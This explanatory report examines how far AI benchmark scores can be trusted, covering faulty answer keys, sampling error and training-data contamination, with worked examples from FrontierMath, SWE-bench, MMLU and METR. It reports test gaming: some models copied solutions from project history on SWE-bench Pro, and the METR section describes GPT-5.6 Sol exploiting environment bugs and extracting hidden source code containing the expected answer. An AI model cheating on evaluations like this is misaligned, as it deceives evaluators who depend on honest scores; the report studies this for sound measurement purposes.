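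The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the second figure looks odd given the audit. Apart from the tasks with lax tests, which a model can still pass, about 23–25% of the benchmark is broken. A model that failed all of those tasks could score no more than about 77%. A model may be able to pass some of them with a lucky guess. According to The Decoder, some models also copied the solution from the project's own history, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark in June after catching them.

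OpenAI had an interest in what the audits found because its models compete on both benchmarks. Its Codex system with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The Decoder also suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to retire SWE-bench Verified because a contaminated test can inflate the scores of rival models, especially open-source ones.

However, OpenAI was criticising first a benchmark it had assembled itself and then one it had recommended. It names specific examples, and rivals can check them because the tasks are public. Its claims about individual faults are therefore quite credible. Outsiders can't judge why OpenAI audited these tests when it did, or whether it would have looked as hard at a benchmark on which its models were comfortably ahead.

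### Whether age and heavy use expose errors

People sometimes find a new benchmark's mistakes quickly. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench on 18 February 2026. It tests whether AI systems can find, fix and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Twelve days later, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review showing that at least four of the weaknesses rated high-severity in the benchmark can't be exploited.

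One of the supposed attacks relies on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to an enormous number. The contract's programming language has blocked this since version 0.8, and the contract uses a later version. In another, an attacker supposedly cancels the same order twice and collects two refunds, but the first cancellation erases a field that the second one needs.

OpenZeppelin found faults in four of the benchmark's 120 weaknesses, so the error rate is at least 3.3%. It read only the more recent part of the set and doesn't say how many items that was, so nobody can calculate a proper rate from its review. All four faults come from contracts for a single project, Tempo, and the rest of the benchmark may be better. OpenZeppelin has an interest in the outcome because it is developing its own AI security tools, but it shows its reasoning line by line, and any competent programmer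 can follow it.

Researchers published MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, in 2020, and for years almost every developer quoted a score on it. In a preprint of December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and looked for cases where all 12 gave the same answer but the key gave a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they found 69 such cases, and that the key was wrong in all 63 they could settle. An earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of these errors, but the other 29 were new, six years after the benchmark came out.

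That earlier review flagged 374 of 5,984 questions, or 6.25%, by the count in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026). Corrections don't automatically carry over to other benchmarks, however. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that benchmark builders freeze their answer labels at release, and that others then copy those labels, including the errors, into new benchmarks.

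Whether a benchmark's questions and answer keys get checked seems to depend less on its age than on whether a competent outsider can read them and has a reason to. EVMbench had such a reader within two weeks. SWE-bench Verified was public and heavily used for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit. FrontierMath was closed to nearly everyone, so the check had to come from its owner.

Heavy use produces a large stock of answers from many models, which a new benchmark lacks. These answers help find suspicious keys, though they work less well than the 63 out of 63 on MMLU suggests. In the same preprint, the 12 models agreed unanimously against only 34 of 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, so a search for unanimous disagreement would have missed the other 51.

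Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question about an image, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. Agreement between 12 models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between 12 people working independently.

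Unanimous AI answers that contradict the key are a good reason to suspect it on an easy test, but on a test at the edge of what models can do, the answers are probably wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. According to the keys, 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, a standard exam set, and 79% were wrong on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of the MedXpertQA keys may be wrong, but hardly enough to explain that rate. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), researchers checked three disputed science questions by hand and found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

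### Auditing a random sample

All of these searches start from items that look suspicious, so they can show that a benchmark has errors but not how many. A random sample can, and it doesn't have to be large. Anybody with access to the items and the right expertise can do it:

1. Draw the items at random from the whole benchmark, including those that every model gets right.
2. Have at least two qualified people solve each item without seeing the key, any model's answer or each other's work. For a coding task, they write a repair from the description alone and then run the tests on it. They should also run a deliberately incomplete repair, which the tests ought to reject.
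3. Compare their answers with the key. Where they differ, let somebody argue for the key before deciding.
4. Record whether each fault lowers scores or raises them.
5. Calculate the highest error rate that is consistent with the result.

Suppose the lease company lets two tenancy lawyers do this with 30 items and they find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is e, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − e)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when e is 9.5%, so the error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Dividing three by the number of items gives approximately the same upper limit. The table gives the upper limits, at 95% confidence, for a large benchmark. They are slightly lower for a benchmark with only 200 items.

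| Faulty items found | Sample of 30 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 12.4% | 7.6% |

A limit of 10% on the share of wrong answer keys would be enough to reject a claim that a model scoring 40% can be left to advise tenants, because correcting the keys couldn't lift the score much above 50%. With the same limit, we couldn't tell whether a model scoring 91% has any real weaknesses left.

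The limits also assume that auditors notice every fault, and FrontierMath's first reviewers evidently didn't. If the true rate was 42% and they reported 5%, they caught about one fault in eight. Auditors therefore have to solve the problems blind, which takes a lot of time. If two mathematicians each spent two days on each of thirty FrontierMath problems, the audit would take 120 working days of their combined time.

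AI screening can reduce the work of checking if people also check some of what it passes. Jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to review Terminal-Bench 2, whose creators had already spent an average of three hours checking each task. It flagged 15 tasks. He judged two to be false alarms and said three were beyond his expertise. But screening can miss many flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic warning signs on 373 MMLU questions and found each caught only 22–44% of the flaws experts had identified, although there were only nine.

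Suppose a screen flags 30 of the 200 lease items. The lawyers check 15 of the flagged items and find 12 faulty, which suggests 24 faulty items among the 30. They also check 30 of the 170 items the screen passed and find one faulty, which suggests about six among the 170. The best estimate is therefore 30 faulty items, or 15% of the benchmark. But one fault in 30 is consistent with a rate as high as 14.9%, which would mean 25 faulty items among the 170 instead of six. The lawyers' next few hours are therefore better spent checking more of the items the screen passed.

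## Working out how much of the score is chance

Suppose the two lawyers have checked all 200 lease items and corrected every faulty key, and the model still scores 82%. Part of that score is luck, because the company could have written 200 other questions and the model could have answered these differently on another run. The standard error is an estimate of how much this kind of luck typically changes a score.

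For a score of p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. For the lease test, √(0.82 × 0.18/200) is 2.7 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% interval is 82% plus or minus 5.3 points. To halve that margin, the company would have to write 600 more questions.

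The formula assumes the items are independent. Suppose the 200 questions came from 40 leases, with five questions on each. A model that misreads one lease will probably miss several of its questions. If answers about the same lease have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The standard error is then 4.0 points, and the 200 questions carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Outsiders can make this correction only if the owner of a private test explains how its items are grouped.

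The formula is also unreliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five AI systems to prove or disprove 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Four systems scored 0%. The formula gives those four a standard error of zero, as if they were certain to fail on any similar set of problems.

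The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score, and it calculates the standard error at that possible true rate instead of at the score itself. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 68 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.3% |
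| 2 of 68 | −1.1% to 7.0% | 0.8% to 10.1% |
| 40 of 41 | 92.8% to 102.3% | 87.4% to 99.6% |
| 164 of 200 | 76.7% to 87.3% | 76.1% to 86.7% |

For the lease test the choice hardly matters. For the other three, the simple interval is absurd.

The second row shows the result for the fifth system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems. Its interval overlaps with that of the systems that solved none, so the result is weak evidence that it would beat them on another set. Still, mathematicians had not solved either problem before, and the checked proofs are valid even if luck helped the system find them.

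### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

The third row is Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 97.6%, and the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI repeated the figure in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, but Epoch AI normally reports scores only on the 41 private ones. Solving 40 of 41 gives 97.6%, while 42 of 43 would give 97.7%. Two other scores in OpenAI's table, 87.8% and 73.2%, correspond to 36 and 30 problems out of 41. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% doesn't quite match, since 34 of 41 is 82.9%, but someone may have rounded it twice.

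Astra missed one problem, for a score of 97.6%, and its true rate on problems of this kind could be from about 87% to 99.6%. If the true rate were 87.4%, the standard error would be 5.2 points, so a lucky run could just reach 97.6%, about two standard errors higher.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% in the same table, missing five problems. To compare two models that took the same test, we need only the problems that one solved and the other didn't. If Astra's one miss is among Fable 5's five, the models differ on four problems, all of which Astra solved. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. If Astra missed a problem that Fable 5 solved, the split is five to one, and the chance of a split at least that lopsided is 22%. Either way, Astra's lead of almost ten points could well be luck. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, missing 11 problems, and two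 equally good models would differ by that much less than 1% of the time.

The 1% is the probability of a gap that large if the models were equal, not the probability that they are equal.

QbitAI reports 90.2% for Fable 5 instead of 87.8%. The two figures differ by one problem, and which one is right doesn't affect the comparison with Astra.

None of these intervals accounts for picking the best of several results, which can inflate a score here as it can on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's post describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". A model with a true rate of 93% at every effort setting would have a 21% chance of solving at least 40 of the 41 problems in a single run. If OpenAI ran four settings and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one run would do so is 61%. Much of the gain from higher effort settings is probably real, since more effort usually helps, but the highest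 score alone doesn't show how much.

Small samples can hide real differences as well as exaggerate them. On the older version of Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't. Epoch AI reported that this 30-point difference was not statistically significant. The simple formula gives about a 3% probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap, which most researchers would call significant. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the 18 solved problems could have been split between the two groups, gives about 7%. The exact test is more reliable with numbers this small, so 48 problems were too few to settle whether the gap was due to chance.

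### Equal scores from different problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, both of which scored 13%. In the first, Epoch AI staff gave the model the problems through the ChatGPT web app and marked the answers by hand. In the second, they ran it through OpenAI's API on Epoch AI's own harness. The model solved six of the 48 private problems each time. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so only four were solved both times. The matching scores therefore make the results look more repeatable than they were.

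If GPT-5 Pro had the same chance of solving every problem, the two runs should have shared fewer than one solved problem. If it could always solve some problems and never the others, they should have shared all six. They shared four, which can be used to divide the variance into two parts.

The total variance for a single problem is 0.125 × 0.875, or 0.109. When a model has a chance q of solving a problem, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the run-to-run variance. The runs disagreed on four of the 48 problems, so the run-to-run variance is about half of 4/48, or 0.042. The other 0.068 arises because some problems are much easier for the model than others.

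Repeating the test reduces only the run-to-run variance. With k runs, the standard error is √((0.068 + 0.042/k)/48). To measure how the model does on only these 48 problems, leave out the 0.068, because the set of problems is fixed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST base their guidance on this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). They call performance on a fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all the items that might have been in the set "generalized accuracy".

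| Runs per problem | Standard error of generalized accuracy | Standard error of benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

After five runs, further runs barely reduce the standard error in the middle column. Writing 48 more problems and running the model once on all 96 would reduce it to 3.4 points, lower than any number of runs on the original 48 could. But a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks to write, while another run takes only computing time, so evaluators tend to repeat runs instead.

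The split is rough because it depends on four disagreements. The two runs also used different setups, so some of what looks like chance may come from the web app's tools.

OpenAI's launch post has a better example of failures clustering on the same items. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four independent attempts. When it failed a task on one attempt, it usually failed on the other three too, so a single run gives a fairly good idea of which tasks it can't solve.

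Extra attempts can still change a headline claim. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. That count pools attempts by different models at different times. A problem that models solve only one time in ten has an 88% chance of being solved at least once in 20 tries. Every problem can therefore have been solved without any model ever scoring 100%.

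Which variance is larger matters to anyone who wants to use a model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid or hand to a person, while another may fail on different tasks every time. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task to tell these apart, and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option that evaluators weigh against cost. The table above supports using repeated runs to learn how consistent a model is, but gives less support to the idea that five runs will make a small benchmark precise.

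### Mixed models

The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, but it makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. In the GPT-5 Pro example, it is 4.8 points, but the correct figure for the 48 problems themselves is 2.9. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the kind of question it samples. A company that says its model can read tenancy agreements is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

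Keller and colleagues recommend a third method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this regression gives each AI model a capability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the odds of a right answer from the gap between them. An AI model with a capability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, since 1/(1 + e^−1.5) is 0.82, and a 38% chance on a question of difficulty 2. The regression treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve, and the width of that curve indicates how much a different set of questions might have changed the score.

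NIST's *New Report* summarizes a test of this approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. Running each question several times narrowed them somewhat, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

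The method also picks up differences that an average hides. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, the models were less consistent on any one question, but the questions were closer in difficulty. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore write new table problems but repeat the logic problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models, which is a reason to doubt claims that a model has reached "expert level" because it passed the questions labelled that way.

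The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. NIST argues that evaluators can check some of these, and that a failed check may expose a flaw in the benchmark. The method helps least with new and rarely run benchmarks, where the intervals are widest, because difficulty estimates from two or three models are much less steady than estimates from 22. It also can't make a set of questions representative. FrontierMath's problems aren't a random sample of mathematics, because its authors wrote about what they knew, so an interval for "problems like these" covers only problems that similar authors might have written.

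### Too few long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's score as a length of time instead of a percentage. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has a model attempt each task six times. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length, measured by how long people took. The model's "time horizon" is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model works.

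Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, as it did for GPT-5 Pro. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the inconsistent ones, two-thirds of the variance is between tasks, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it.

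METR has very few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. Only five of its 228 take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). If a model's results on those five followed GPT-5's pattern, the standard error of its success rate would be 22 percentage points with one run per task and 19 with six. By the Wilson formula, a model that succeeds on all five could have a true success rate as low as 57%. METR therefore can't tell whether 16 hours is near such a model's limit or far below it.

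The Decoder gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. Even if horizons double every four months, which is faster than their average from 2019 through 2025, the Opus 4.6 interval covers more than a year of progress. Its lower end is barely above METR's estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months before Opus 4.6.

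Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she says METR increasingly has to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. She still concluded that her January forecasts were much too cautious. Timothy B. Lee is more sceptical. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), he argues that nobody can tell whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. A single estimate can't settle this. Comparisons between models are probably somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because every model attempts the same tasks and a wrong human time shifts all their results together.

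The analysis also adds uncertainty. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. This is reassuring about the intervals for those 14 models, but less so for models near the top of the range.

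With GPT-5.6 Sol, a decision about scoring mattered more than sampling error. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
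|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The intervals in the last column reflect sampling error, and more tasks would narrow them. The differences between the rows come from how cheating is scored, so more tasks wouldn't remove them. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have done the work honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work that nobody saw the model do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Anyone who quotes one should also say how cheating was scored, since the same set of runs gives 11 hours under one rule and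 270 hours under another.

METR has since extended its set of tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information for the claims that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

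That figure is third-hand, and a 40-hour week lies inside the old intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so without the new interval we can't tell whether it shows a clear advance on either model. Longer tasks should help to narrow that interval, but the human times for them are estimates. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are 30% too high, every model that reaches those tasks will appear to have a longer horizon than it does, and running the models again won't reveal the error.

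## Judging whether the model has seen the test

A score with a narrow margin of error can still mislead if the model saw the answers in training. Suppose the lease company posts its 200 questions and answers online in May, and a developer trains its next model on web text collected in August. The model could score 95% by reproducing the published answers, without being any better at answering new questions about notice periods. Running the test again wouldn't reveal this, because the model would give the same memorised answers.

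### Routes of exposure

The best-known way for test questions to enter a model's training data is through pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. They can also enter in later stages, when developers train the model on selected examples and exercises. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. In the data for one of the later stages, they found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team, which reports a ZebraLogic score, had filtered its data for test questions and has since fixed the error. Outsiders can't run the same check on a closed model, so this finding is no reason to think Olmo is worse than its rivals.

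A model with web search can also find answers during the test. A private item is no longer fully private once an evaluator sends it to the provider's server. Epoch AI typed its private Tier 4 problems into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI because the models it wanted to test were not available any other way at the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it used another company's servers "for data security", which is possible only with open-weight models.

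Finally, the harness can contain test material. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents (models that act through tools). It confirmed that in four of them test material had got into the prompts, the worked examples or another part of the harness or scoring.

| Route | Does newness close it? | Does secrecy close it? |
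|---|---|---|
| Items in pretraining or later training | Yes, for models whose training ended before the test came out | Yes, until the items leak, unless the developer has them already |
| Close variants in training | No, since variants can be older than the test | No, since variants need not come from the test |
| Answers found by search | Partly, until copies spread | Yes for the items, but not for older sources that contain the solution |
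| Items logged by a provider | Only for the first run on that provider's servers | No |
| Leaks in the harness | No | No |

A benchmark therefore tends to stay new for one generation of models. To tell whether it is new to a particular model, a reader needs to know when that model's training data ends. OpenAI gives 1 June 2024 for GPT-4.1, but Yang and colleagues found no documented date for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

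### How many copies it takes

One copy of a test in the training text may barely raise a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text. To this text they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems, with worked solutions, from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those that had seen none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

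The contaminated models were only reciting the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, these models solved at most 0.02% of them. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none of the models could do competition mathematics without the copies. A large model that can already do some of it might gain more from seeing the solutions.

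The threshold of 100 copies doesn't apply to commercial models either. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies of the test, at 1.4 million tokens each, made up 2% of its training text. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, the figure Spiesberger and colleagues give for some Llama 4 runs, 100 copies would be less than one part in 200,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra fresh text weakens the effect of contamination, but also that larger models gain more from the same number of copies. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger at commercial scale.

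Randomness easily disrupts recitation, which offers one way to detect it. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model that recites a solution has to choose the right token every time. If it has a 99% chance of choosing each one correctly, it will complete 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. A model that works the answer out can recover from an odd choice of word. Comparing scores at two temperatures might therefore expose memorisation in larger models too, though Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test any that could also solve the problems without having memorised them.

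### Soft contamination

A developer can remove every copy of the test and still train on the same problems in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text for the passages closest in meaning to each test item, then had an AI model judge whether learning to solve the problem in a passage would be enough to solve the item. They found at least one such passage for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of harder programming contest problems.

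Those percentages depend heavily on the AI judge. When checked against human labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. Each item had at least 100 chances of a false match, so a false-match rate of 1.4% would be enough to produce the 76% on its own. But a stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which must have removed many false matches, and the first judge also missed some real duplicates. The finding for MBPP is hardly surprising in any case, since one of its items asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written.

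The training experiment is more informative. The researchers took MuSR, a benchmark of 250 questions that require reasoning through long stories, and split it in half. For each of the 125 questions in one half, they generated four variants with the same logic and mixed these 500 variants into 9,500 ordinary training examples. They trained three models on this mixture and, for comparison, the same three on 10,000 clean examples. The table shows the advantage of the contaminated models over the clean ones after ten passes through the data.

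| Model | Gain on questions with variants in training | Gain on the other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

An auditor who doesn't know about the variants might compare the two halves to see whether exposure raised the score. She would see a difference of three to six points, when the true inflation on the exposed half is 13 to 17. The held-out half's score has risen too, so it is no longer a reliable baseline. With 125 questions in each half, she would probably attribute even that small difference to chance.

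These experiments don't establish how common such inflation is outside the laboratory. The researchers chose four variants per 10,000 examples because they estimated that rate for MBPP, whose exercises are commonplace, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. With Olmo, the gain on the other half appeared only late in training, partly because the clean model got worse. In a separate experiment on ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model was learning Python more than the test itself.

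Whether soft contamination matters depends on the claim. A model trained on thousands of questions about one-page leases will do well on more of them. That is fine for a charity whose tenants ask those questions, but it undermines the company's claim that the model can read tenancy agreements. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second test of the same ability, since a gain on only one test points to familiarity with that test. The model has to be able to do some of the second test already. For MuSR, they used a set of detective puzzles as the second test. Olmo scored 28% on these, and guessing would give about 24%, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence.

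### Answers found during the test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent that makes many web searches before answering, on six medical benchmarks and inspected the pages it opened. On MedMCQA, a 2022 set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent came across the answers to 24% of the questions, compared with 1% for MedXpertQA and 2% for a medical subset of Humanity's Last Exam, both from 2025. Using a newer benchmark evidently reduces this kind of contamination but doesn't prevent it. Some of the difference must also come from exam-preparation websites, which copy old exam questions freely.

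When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question, it got the question right 95% of the time. Leaving out the questions whose answers it found lowers its overall score only slightly, from 87% to 85%, assuming they were no easier than the rest.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but this seems too high. The figure appears to compare the agent's score on the whole Humanity's Last Exam subset, 24.8%, with its score on the questions where its searches found no benchmark-related pages, 20.8%. Most of the benchmark-related pages it did find contained no answer. Its searches found the answer to three of the 149 questions, and leaving those out lowers its score by 1.5 points.

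A model can see many of a test's answers without its score rising much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the exam set MedQA. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it can't have gained much from those pages. An agent that knew less medicine would have gained more from them.

### Detecting exposure

A developer with the training data can search it for test items. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied these and several other published filters to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. So when a developer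 says it decontaminated its data, readers can take this to mean that it removed most near-verbatim copies and not much else.

Someone without the training data can test for exposure by measuring how much probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a question and its solution. This test is very sensitive, at least in small models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on a single copy of the MATH benchmark made nearly all their models better at predicting its solutions than they estimated any amount of clean training could, but did not noticeably raise the models' scores. The test can therefore flag exposure that doesn't raise scores, and it can miss reworded items that do. Hayes and colleagues had found such tests to be of limited use on large pretrained models, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their result may conflict with this. The tester also needs the model's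 token probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold.

Another method is to write new items that match the old ones and see whether the score drops, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K. The new items have to be equally hard for the comparison to be valid. Yang and colleagues paired 199 software faults from SWE-bench Verified with faults from the same projects that were not in any version of SWE-bench, matching them on date, length and size of repair. They gave two models only the project's name and a description of the fault, and asked which files the repair had changed. A model that does much better on the benchmark's faults may be remembering them.

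The description named a file that the repair had changed in about 30% of cases. The researchers removed every pair in which either description did this, along with one pair that described the same fault twice, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark faults and 61% of the others, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to +23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, with an interval from −7 to +21.

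Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the repairs, but their marking program recognised only one of the five answers that human reviewers counted as reproductions, so they drew no conclusion from the test. Their audit did not establish that the models had trained on the benchmark or that anything had inflated the models' scores. The comparison faults were also public, and the models may have seen them, which would shrink the gap.

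A bigger study might not settle this either, even if it used all 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified. At the same rate of loss, only about 250 pairs would be left. With the same variability, a study would need about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

The audit rated 27 possible routes of exposure on the leaderboard, three for each of the nine set-ups, and found none that it could call closed. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the rules required complete evidence to call a route closed and counted missing records as unknown.

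### The held-out problems in FrontierMath

The owner of a private test can compare a model's score on the problems whose answers the developer has with its score on the rest. The table shows the results Epoch AI published for GPT-5.4 Pro. The earlier results, for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and tier | OpenAI had the answers | Held out | Gap |
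|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | −32 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 | −14 |

The gap in the first row could reflect inflation, but it could also be due to chance. If a model solves about half the problems in both parts, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/237 + 0.25/53), or 7.6 points, so chance alone can produce gaps of up to about 15 points in either direction. The observed gap is compatible with both no inflation and inflation of 25 points. If having the answers had added ten points, a comparison this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

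The gap also can't show anything OpenAI gained from having the questions to all 290 problems, because that would raise both scores alike.

In Tier 4, the models did better on the held-out problems. Withholding a problem can't make it easier, and chance would split GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solved problems this unevenly about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The held-out problems are therefore probably easier for these models, or contain fewer errors. The three Tier 4 rows are not independent evidence of this, because the models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that at least one earlier model had solved.

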